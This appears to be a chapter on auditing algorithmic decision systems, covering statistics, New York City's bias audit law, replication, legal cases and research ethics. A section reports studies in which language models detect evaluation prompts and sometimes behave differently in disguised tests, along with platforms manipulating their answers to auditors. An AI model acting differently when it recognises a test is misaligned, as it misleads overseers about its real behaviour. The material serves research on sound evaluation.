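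Analyzing each position separately can flag disparities that arose by chance, because rates vary more in small groups. Suppose 40 Black and 200 white people apply for a job and each has a 50% chance of a recommendation. The Black applicants' rate will fall below four-fifths of the white applicants' rate about 12% of the time. With 1,700 postings, some flags are likely to be due to chance unless the analysis also tests for statistical significance. But chance cannot easily explain large gaps in positions with thousands of applicants.

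Real applications can reveal the effect of proxies for race, such as schools, hobbies or gaps in employment, which an experiment that changes only the names holds constant. They also show which jobs each group applies for, which a researcher inventing résumés would have to guess.

Application records can also be used to track one person across employers. The researchers report that the software screened some people out everywhere they applied, because so many employers relied on the same vendor. This finding can only be based on people who applied more than once, and with 4 million applications from 3.4 million people, there can be at most about 600,000 of them.

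Black and white applicants in the records may differ in experience, so only name-swapping can show that the software treats equally qualified applicants differently because of a demographic signal. Adverse impact is a reason to ask the employer to justify its criteria, but it does not prove that the software used race or that its recommendations were wrong.

A vendor could combine the two methods because it has both the software and the records. It could find the positions with large disparities, then change one feature at a time in copies of real applications to learn what caused the disparities. An outside researcher can rarely do either without the vendor's help.

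### New York City's bias audit

New York City requires this kind of analysis. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

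Despite its name, this bias audit requires no experiment. The auditor usually works from records of past decisions and calculates

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 600 white men (50%), the highest rate of any group, and 70 of 200 Black women (35%). The impact ratio for Black women is 35/50, or 0.70. The auditor has to report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, which would fail the four-fifths rule, and keep using the tool.

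If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. In the earlier example, men's scores averaged 80 and women's 77.8. If equal numbers of men and women applied, about 55.5% of men and 44.5% of women would score above the overall median, giving an impact ratio of 0.80. If an employer interviewed only people who scored above 90, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.60.

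The city's rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has not used the tool before. Combining data is risky because the adverse impact in the 4 million applications disappeared when positions were pooled. A more useful audit would report ratios for each type of job and at the cutoff the employer uses.

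For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may consider its software exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

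New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and reported at least 17 possible violations in December 2025. The department's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who do not know that software assessed them have little reason to complain.

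## How far a result applies

Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads that six testers posted in the autumn of 2018. Matias and colleagues warn that this rate does not represent all advertising on Facebook and is most informative about the weeks in which they measured it. They also could not say who or what inside the company had made the mistakes. Most audits conducted from outside a company have these limits. In some, the system may also detect the test and behave differently while it lasts.

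### From test cases to all cases

Auditors choose hard cases because a study of ordinary shoe ads might need thousands of them to catch a single mistake. The error rate over all ads is a weighted average, Σ wₖeₖ, where eₖ is the error rate for ads of kind k and wₖ is their share of all ads. An audit estimates eₖ for the kinds it includes, but not wₖ. In this table, the first two error rates come from the Facebook audit and the other inputs are invented.

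| Kind of permissible ad | Share of all ads | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks and parades | 2% | 11.1% (9 of 81) | 0.22% |
| Products sharing a candidate's surname | 3% | 0.6% (1 of 157) | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| All ads | 100% | | 0.34% |

On these assumptions, Facebook wrongly blocks about one permissible ad in 300, a twelfth of the rate in the audit. This estimate depends heavily on the error rate assumed for the ads nobody tested. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the overall rate would be about 1.2%. But a charity that advertises civic events still faces an error rate closer to 11%, however rare such ads are.

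The best remedy is to report error rates for each kind of case, as Matias and colleagues did, so that anyone who learns the real mix of cases can reweight them. Reweighting cannot account for kinds that the team left out, such as ads for news articles and LGBTQ gatherings, which Facebook had reportedly also blocked. Auditors would have to draw test items from the platform's real traffic to cover those, and outsiders rarely see that traffic. Averages over a sample can also hide effects that cancel out, as on X, and a result for one language model may not hold for another.

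How far a result applies also depends on the testers used. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark against real users, nobody can know whether an effect found with sock puppets exists outside the experiment. Researchers can create this benchmark by also collecting data from volunteers, as Hannák and colleagues did with 200 Google users. They can then check whether the sock puppets' feeds resemble real ones.

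Urman and colleagues observed in 2023 that independent audits concentrated on online platforms and were rare in hiring, policing, insurance and banking. They knew of no audits of the algorithms that governments use for visas and deportations, because outsiders could not get access. Researchers have audited the systems they could access, which are not necessarily the ones that do the most harm, so the published audits provide little evidence of how common systematic error is in decision-making systems generally.

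### Results with a date

Companies change their policies, reviewer training and software without announcing it. AdFisher's gender result, for example, was inconclusive when the researchers repeated the experiment two months later. The ethics board at Matias and colleagues' university decided it did not need to review their audit, because findings about two companies' systems at one moment were not generalizable enough.

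Repeating an audit is harder than it sounds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier sock-puppet studies in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the main earlier study. They ran accounts in pairs. Both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, and one also took an extra action, such as liking certain videos or watching them for longer.

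Earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but in 2025 watching a video had the most influence. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar in 2025, compared with 35% in an earlier study.

It is uncertain how much of this reflects a new algorithm. After the experiment, the researchers used European data-protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. Most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok did not register them when users made them through its website. This may be why following looked weak in 2025. The researchers had also replaced outdated topics, such as a sports event from the year of the original study. In addition, differences between countries looked very large under a strict measure of hashtag overlap but modest under a looser one.

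The replication took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was no longer available, and another's lacked essential parts. TikTok changed its page structure several times during the work. It also banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. Mosnar and colleagues recommend that auditors publish their code and every item the platform recommended, since otherwise nobody can tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the available videos. They also favour longitudinal audits, which use one method continuously, over single studies that someone tries to reconstruct years later.

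Even an exact repeat of an audit needs a large sample to detect change. Suppose researchers audit the letting agency again with 1,600 letters and find a gap of 5 percentage points between younger and older writers, down from 15. The first estimate has a standard error of 4.9 points and the second 2.5, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(4.9² + 2.5²), or about 5.5. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −1 to 21 points, so the agency may have improved a great deal or not at all.

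A meta-analysis would combine the two audits, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. The second audit gets about four times the weight of the first, and the combined gap is 7 points. This is a better estimate than either audit alone if the agency treated people the same way throughout. If the agency replaced its software between the audits, the combined gap describes neither the old system nor the new one. Meta-analysis has worked well for hiring discrimination, where the gap between white and Black applicants changed little in 25 years. Matias and colleagues doubt that audits of software will always find such lasting patterns.

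Researchers checking a remedy may do better to run a new comparison than to rely on the old audit. Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction for housing ads by running copies of ads with and without it, so they did not have to assume that nothing else at Meta had changed since the lawsuit.

Sequential testing reduces the number of ads needed for frequent audits. A team that checks an ordinary significance test after every few ads, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will get far too many false alarms. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks. Suppose the team wants to know whether a platform wrongly blocks more than 1% of permissible ads, and would consider 5% unacceptable. The team keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 5 (0.05/0.01) for each blocked ad and by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99) for each published one, and stops if the score reaches 20.

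If the true error rate is 1% or less and the decisions are independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the team continues. With Facebook's 17.5% error rate for park ads, the test would stop within 20 ads about 73% of the time, whereas the team posted 40. But the observed error rate tends to be too high when the test stops, because the team stops just after a mistake. A sequential test is therefore good for detecting a problem, but a fixed sample is better for measuring its size.

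### Who or what caused the error

An ad may be wrongly blocked because of a vague policy, a crude filter, poor training or one tired reviewer, and the refusal looks the same in each case. Outsiders can sometimes rule out one cause with a better-designed test item. Ali and colleagues did this with nearly transparent pictures that software could read but users could not see. Researchers usually need to change something inside the organisation to separate the remaining causes.

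Some experiments randomize whether a decision-maker sees an algorithm's advice. In a well-known example, a judge decided on pretrial release with an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and without it in others. These experiments estimate how the advice affects human decisions. An audit study instead leaves the human and the software as they are, and estimates how together they treat different test items. A system can do well in one kind of study and badly in the other, for instance if advice makes a clerk more accurate on average but harsher towards older people.

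Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the tool, for example by coming to trust it too much, growing tired of its alerts or learning when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to capture this. In an invented example, the letting agency's clerk gets the following share of decisions right:

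| The clerk's experience of the advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Has it today for the first time | 78% |
| Has always had it, including today | 72% |
| Has always had it until today | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is 72 − 78 = −6, perhaps because the clerk has stopped checking the advice. These add up to the global effect, 72 − 70 = 2, which is what the agency gains by using the tool all the time. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4, meaning that the clerk now does worse without the tool than if the tool had never existed.

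Many trials randomize whether the clerk sees advice on each decision, which mixes these effects. The clerk then has the advice about half the time and becomes about half as habituated to it as under permanent use. If accuracy falls in proportion to past exposure, the clerk gets 75% right with advice and 68% without it. The trial would measure a benefit of 7 points, although permanent use would bring only 2.

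Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each decision-maker to a schedule instead. Some always receive the algorithm's advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at staggered dates. This design can estimate all four effects without bias if the decision-makers do not influence one another and the algorithm stays fixed. But it needs more decision-makers, because fewer contribute to each comparison.

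An agency willing to cooperate could combine both kinds of experiment by randomizing the birth year on each letter and whether the clerk sees the software's ranking. If the age gap were 15 points with the ranking and 5 without it, the ranking would account for 10 points. The remaining 5 could reflect the clerk's own prejudice or an indirect effect of the ranking, since a clerk who has worked with it for years may have learned to prefer the people it ranked highly.

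### Systems that recognise the test

Suppose the letting agency works out which letters come from the auditors. It still invites 120 of the 200 younger writers, but it now invites 120 of the older ones instead of 90, and it treats its real enquirers as before. The auditors find no gap. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls it audit manipulation when a platform changes its answers to the auditor but not to its other users.

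They mention two cases in which outsiders found such discrepancies at Meta. In one, the company had given researchers inconsistent data. In the other, Facebook's feed algorithm behaved differently during a study of the feed than it had before. Neither discrepancy by itself proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if an auditor has only one channel to the system, and the platform controls the answers on it, no number of queries can expose a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. In that case, the auditor has assessed only the channel, not the service.

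Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can always appear both fair and honest if it knows which decision rules the auditor would find believable. At least one believable rule must also pass the fairness test, or the auditor would have had no need to run the audit, so the platform can answer according to that rule. Judging plausibility by a public dataset therefore doesn't protect the auditor, because the platform can see the same dataset.

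*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that must not change any answer it has given the auditor. The auditor keeps requesting answers until every model that the platform could be using and that fits those answers has nearly the same fairness score. The platform then cannot switch to a much less fair model without contradicting a past answer. This works less well for very flexible models, because their answers on a few hundred cases do little to constrain their answers on others.

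Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend that auditors privately collect cases whose true answers they already know. For the letting agency, these could be real pensioners' enquiries and the replies they received. If the auditor includes similar enquiries in the test, the agency's changed answers will contradict the known ones. The agency changed 30 of its 200 answers to older writers (15%), so an auditor who tolerates 10% disagreement would probably detect the changes. But an agency with a gap of 5 points would need to change only 10 answers (5%), and would probably go undetected.

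These results assume the worst case, in which the platform recognises every query. An ordinary audit study avoids this by keeping the test secret, which is much of the reason for using realistic letters and accounts. Partial recognition still biases the estimate. If a system recognises a share q of the test items, then

measured gap = q × gap when it recognises the test + (1 − q) × gap when it does not.

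If the true gap is 15 points, but the system recognises 60% of the items as tests and treats those equally, the audit will measure a gap of 6 points. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 15.

### Language models that notice evaluations

A language model may have learned from its training what tests look like and respond to them differently, even if its developer intended no deception. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, and companies have since released newer ones.

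This measures what models can do when asked directly. It does not show that they do it unprompted, or that it affects their behaviour. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined behaviour by asking six models to continue sentences about people with certain physical traits, and varying whether the prompt resembled a test of gender bias. Test-like prompts made the models choose "they" more often and "he" less often. However, some of those prompts asked outright for a "gendered pronoun", which changes the task as well as revealing its purpose.

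Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, compared obvious and disguised tests more directly by having 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. In the obvious version, the requests were identical except for the names, and the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. In the disguised version, the people's circumstances also differed, but these were balanced across many prompts so that no group had more compelling circumstances overall. The racial disparity was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

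In Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. When four applications differed only in names signalling race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal ranks may be the sensible answer to otherwise identical applications rather than a sign that the models hid their bias when they noticed the test. The models did recognise the obvious tests, describing 89% of them in their own words as fairness or bias tests, compared with 2% of the disguised ones.

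The disguised tests also showed no significant racial differences. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest Lukk had found, but they could not for lending or emergency care. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. Disguise is therefore useful, because an obvious ranking test produces no usable estimate, but it does not always uncover a hidden bias.

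Li and colleagues advise evaluators to report how easily a model can tell it is being tested, alongside the test's results. One way to check this is to measure how often the model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in the developer's safety evaluations and in real traffic, and finds the two similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

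*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that warning. Heidari and colleagues could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and it may have reflected differences in subject or style between the two sets of prompts. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

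An auditor of hiring software can reduce the risk that the model will detect the test by sending varied, realistic applications through an employer's ordinary website. The model then receives the same instructions as it does for real applicants, so only the applications can reveal the test.

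## Law, deception and harm to others

Matias and colleagues tested whether Facebook and Google blocked ads that their political ad rules allowed. They did not test for the opposite mistake, publishing campaign ads from people who had not verified their identity, because that would have required placing campaign ads. The lead researchers worked for a university with 501(c)(3) status, and US federal law forbids charities with this tax status to place ads that support a candidate.

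Researchers without that status might avoid the ban, but each wrongly published ad they detected would still expose voters to material that the rules were meant to stop. For example, if a team submitted 200 unverified campaign ads and the platform published 40, the team would measure a 20% error rate by showing voters those 40 ads. Testing for wrongly blocked ads does less harm because nobody sees the ad when Facebook makes an error, such as blocking an ad for a national park.

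Le Pochat and colleagues avoided this problem by examining ads that other people had already placed. Li, Zhang and colleagues used nude images of women who did not exist, so X harmed no real victim when it failed to remove some of the images. A campaign ad for an invented candidate would also be harmless, but it would not test a rule about real candidates.

### When a tester can sue

American civil rights law gives some testers a legal right of their own. The leading case is *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1982. Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a non-profit group in Richmond, Virginia, suspected the landlord, Havens, of steering Black and white renters to different buildings. In March 1978 it sent two testers, Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, and Kent Willis, who is white, to ask about apartments on the same three days. According to their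 complaint, Havens told Coleman each time that nothing was available but told Willis that it had vacancies.

A person must have suffered an injury to sue in federal court. A lower court had dismissed the testers' claims because it found no injury, but the Supreme Court disagreed about Coleman because of the wording of the Fair Housing Act. Section 804(d) makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that an available home is unavailable. Congress had therefore given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, so Coleman could claim an injury even if she had expected a lie and never meant to rent.

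Willis had no such claim, because Havens had told him the truth. But without his visits, nobody could have shown that Havens lied to Coleman. The Court also held that HOME could sue for damages if the steering had impaired its counselling work and drained its resources. Coleman gained little from the ruling on testers, because she had missed the 180-day deadline for that claim.

The decision suits live housing tests better than most later audits. It depends on a false statement having been made, so a clerk who never answers an older enquirer's e-mail may not have violated a rule like section 804(d). Section 804(a), which covers refusals to rent, applies only after a "bona fide offer", and a tester makes none. A fictitious applicant cannot sue, and the Court did not consider whether the researcher who sent the letter could. A tester's right to sue a landlord also does not protect the tester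 from a lawsuit by a website.

### Breaking a website's terms of service

Most platforms forbid false accounts in their terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up. For years, American researchers feared that breaking this contract could also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access.

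Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper on audit designs, challenged the law in 2016 with three other academics and a journalism organisation. By the final ruling, only the claim of computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then check whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. A senior Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution over such research but could not rule one out.

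In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on 27 March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Wilson and Mislove's plan was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He distinguished areas of the internet open to the public from areas behind an "authentication gate", such as a password that proves who the user is. Under his reading, a person enters without authorization only by bypassing such a gate. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass one, because they would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts and pay any fee the site charged.

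The government had argued that a homepage notice making access conditional on even one term could be enough of a barrier. Bates rejected this because terms of service are long, change often and may sit in fine print, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. He also reasoned that treating them as criminal law would make each website owner "his own legislature", and that courts choose the narrower meaning where a criminal law is ambiguous. Sandvig has described platforms whose terms state that no researcher may use them. On the government's reading, such a clause could have made ordinary research a federal offence.

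Bates ruled in 2020 that violating terms of service is not a crime under one law, but he noted that it may still have consequences for civil liability. He made no special exception for research. Morosini and colleagues, who ran hundreds of false accounts on X, wrongly cite the ruling as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service for research. They also took the sensible precaution of having a law clinic check their approach.

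Bates also did not decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research, because he no longer needed to. He left open whether a site can withdraw permission by sending a researcher a cease-and-desist letter, and whether it is legal to get through a gate with false or borrowed business details. Wilson had once used a borrowed business identity on CareerBuilder but promised not to do so in the planned study. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020) raises the question of whether terms of service could count as a gate in a civil case. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

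Civil lawsuits are the more practical danger. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars under US contract and anti-hacking law after the campaign group used scraped data to document hate speech. Researchers may be unable to afford a case they would win, and may abandon a project after a single cease-and-desist letter. Urman and colleagues report that Meta pressured AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, to shut down a study of Instagram.

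Companies do not always want to enforce their bans on scraping. Urman and colleagues describe a representative of a large platform who had no objection to academic scraping but said the ban had to stay to stop commercial rivals. Another platform gave one of the researchers permission to collect data but, on its lawyers' advice, refused to confirm this in a form that could be shown to a journal. A company can ban scraping with almost no effort, but writing and enforcing an exception for research takes work.

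### What European law gives researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) changes those incentives by legally requiring companies to give researchers access. This duty applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only to research on systemic risks there, such as threats to elections, minors or fundamental rights. It does not help a team studying a letting agency or an ordinary employer's hiring software. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the two routes to access under Article 40.

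| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the platform | Internal data that the public cannot see |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | Vetted researchers at a research organisation, who must publish their results free of charge |
| Where to apply | The platform | A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator |
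| Timing | Without undue delay, and in real time where possible | A decision on the application within 80 working days, unless the regulator needs longer |

Researchers have been able to request internal data from platforms since 29 October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. They can ask for records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform randomly gives users different versions of a feature. A platform may ask the regulator to amend a request because the data do not exist. Commercial secrecy does not automatically justify a refusal, but it may lead to stricter conditions on access.

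These rights cover existing data, and the rules do not require a platform to run a new experiment. Suppose a team wants to know whether displaying an older age on an account brings more gambling ads. It could request records showing which ads real users of each age saw, but older and younger users also behave differently, so those records alone would not isolate the effect of the displayed age. The team could also request the results of any A/B test in which the platform had randomized the displayed age. Without such a test, the team would have to create accounts itself.

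Researchers requesting data must specify what they want without knowing what the platform holds. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) describe this deadlock in *The Great Data Standoff*. The regulation requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data but allows these to be incomplete.

Article 40(12) comes closer to protecting an audit with test accounts. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) says it may cover scraping. Daphne Keller goes further in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), arguing that a platform's terms of service cannot cancel this right. She also thinks researchers should normally be able to collect public posts behind a login if anyone can open an account, but she finds the law's wording inconclusive on that point.

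A sock puppet audit also involves giving the platform false details. Article 40(12) may protect the recording of the feed, but it does not expressly allow the false identity. It is also uncertain whether a feed personalised for one account is "publicly accessible" in the same way as a post that anyone can open. European researchers therefore have a stronger legal basis for scraping than for experiments.

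The Commission has begun to enforce the right to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. One of the three grounds was that X's terms barred researchers from independently collecting public data and its formal procedures further hindered them (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). This ground accounted for €40 million of the fine (Stravato Emes, 2026, *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*). X had 90 working days to fix the problem (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission treated the ban itself as part of the platform's offence, whereas in the United States Bates had decided only that a researcher who ignores such terms is not a criminal.

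Other platforms have faced similar cases. AliExpress made binding commitments on researcher access in June 2025. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) recounts that the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, citing burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. X has also contested researchers' rights in German courts. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press published an account of how researchers won a legal fight for access to X's data under the DSA.

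Formal access to platform data can still be hard to use. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that Meta and TikTok offered the most restrictive access of the platforms it analysed. TikTok made civil society researchers work in a closed environment that checks every script they want to run. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which the official research tools left out about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Finding such gaps requires comparing the official data with what accounts are actually shown, so test accounts are still needed even with better data access. Solarova and colleagues propose that the DSA's yearly compliance audits also use simulated users, which would give at least some such tests an official role.

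### Deceiving people without their consent

Even a lawful audit study usually deceives someone. A landlord or recruiter believes a fictitious applicant is real and often never learns the truth. Researchers don't ask for consent first because doing so would reveal the test.

The usual defence of the deception is that the risk to each person is minimal and that researchers often have no other reliable way to document discrimination. Landlords and recruiters are also responding to the kind of request they handle every day. Urman and colleagues note that telling participants afterwards can also cause harm. A recruiter might be distressed to learn that she had unfairly rejected a minority applicant, or might face legal consequences.

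The most obvious harm is wasted time. If recruiters spent one minute on each of the 83,000 applications that Kline and his co-authors sent, the study took about 1,400 hours of their time, or 13 hours per company. That seems a small burden for evidence about some of the country's largest employers, but it would be much heavier for a shop with one manager.

Fictitious applicants can also take opportunities from real ones. In the letting agency example, the two writers received 210 invitations between them. If the team never replied, the clerk might hold 210 viewing slots for people who would not come. Declining each invitation within an hour could free most of those slots for real enquirers. A false job advertisement may lead real people to spend an evening applying for a job that does not exist.

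Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every fictitious posting and profile that the job or person was not real. This protects anyone who reads the text, but if the ranking software also processes the label, the researchers might be measuring how it treats profiles labeled as fake. Putting the same label on every profile would keep the comparison between groups fair, but the gap might still be larger or smaller than among real applicants.

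Sandvig argues that audits of platforms are easier to justify than the older studies. A landlord notices the time lost to a false enquiry, while a company with vast resources would seldom notice a few hundred accounts. A fault in the company's software may also affect far more people. He therefore wants a legal right to audit that companies could not remove through their terms of service. The comparison is convincing about the burden on the company, but it leaves out people inside and outside the company whom an audit may also affect.

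Matias and colleagues warn that after an audit, an employer may blame individual content reviewers, who are often in insecure jobs, for mistakes that a vague policy or a poor filter caused. Publishing only average results makes it harder to single anyone out. But the audited company knows when the audit took place and may be able to trace the test ads to the reviewers who handled them.

Audits can also affect the platform's users. An ad might change how someone votes, and a sock puppet that posts or replies takes part in other people's conversations. Matias and colleagues limited the number of people who saw their ads. The accounts run by Morosini and colleagues published nothing, but they could like posts and follow authors, which may slightly influence what X shows to others. Scraping raises privacy concerns even when an account only reads. In Keller's example, researchers studying healthcare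 fraud might collect posts from a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard details that identify the patients.

### What ethics boards decide

At American universities, institutional review boards examine research on human subjects before it begins. These boards have treated similar audits differently. A board approved Wilson and Mislove's project, and Morosini and colleagues obtained an exception. The board at Matias and colleagues' university did not consider their results generalizable enough for the federal rules on research ethics to apply.

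That last decision may be correct under the rules, but it is a poor guide to the risks, because a reviewer who loses her job or a volunteer who loses an account suffers the same harm whether or not the findings generalise. Matias and colleagues still followed ordinary research ethics by obtaining the testers' consent, storing the data securely and removing identifying details. They also advise teams to consider encrypted messaging, because a platform under test may be able to read messages between researchers and testers on its services.

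Volunteers may lose their accounts, or an authority may mistake their test for a real offence. Consent covers these risks only if the researchers explain them beforehand, including any they cannot prevent.

Researchers may also lack protection. In the experience of Urman and colleagues, university lawyers typically advise against collecting platform data, while ethics boards say this is outside their responsibility. Researchers then often go ahead without formal approval, and their university may not defend them if a company sues. A professor with tenure can usually count on the university's lawyers, but someone on a short contract could lose a career or even a residence permit. Sandvig suggests that tenured researchers should run the risky audits. Urman and colleagues agree that tenured researchers are safer, but point out that they are a less diverse group and may overlook harms that others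 would have thought to test for.
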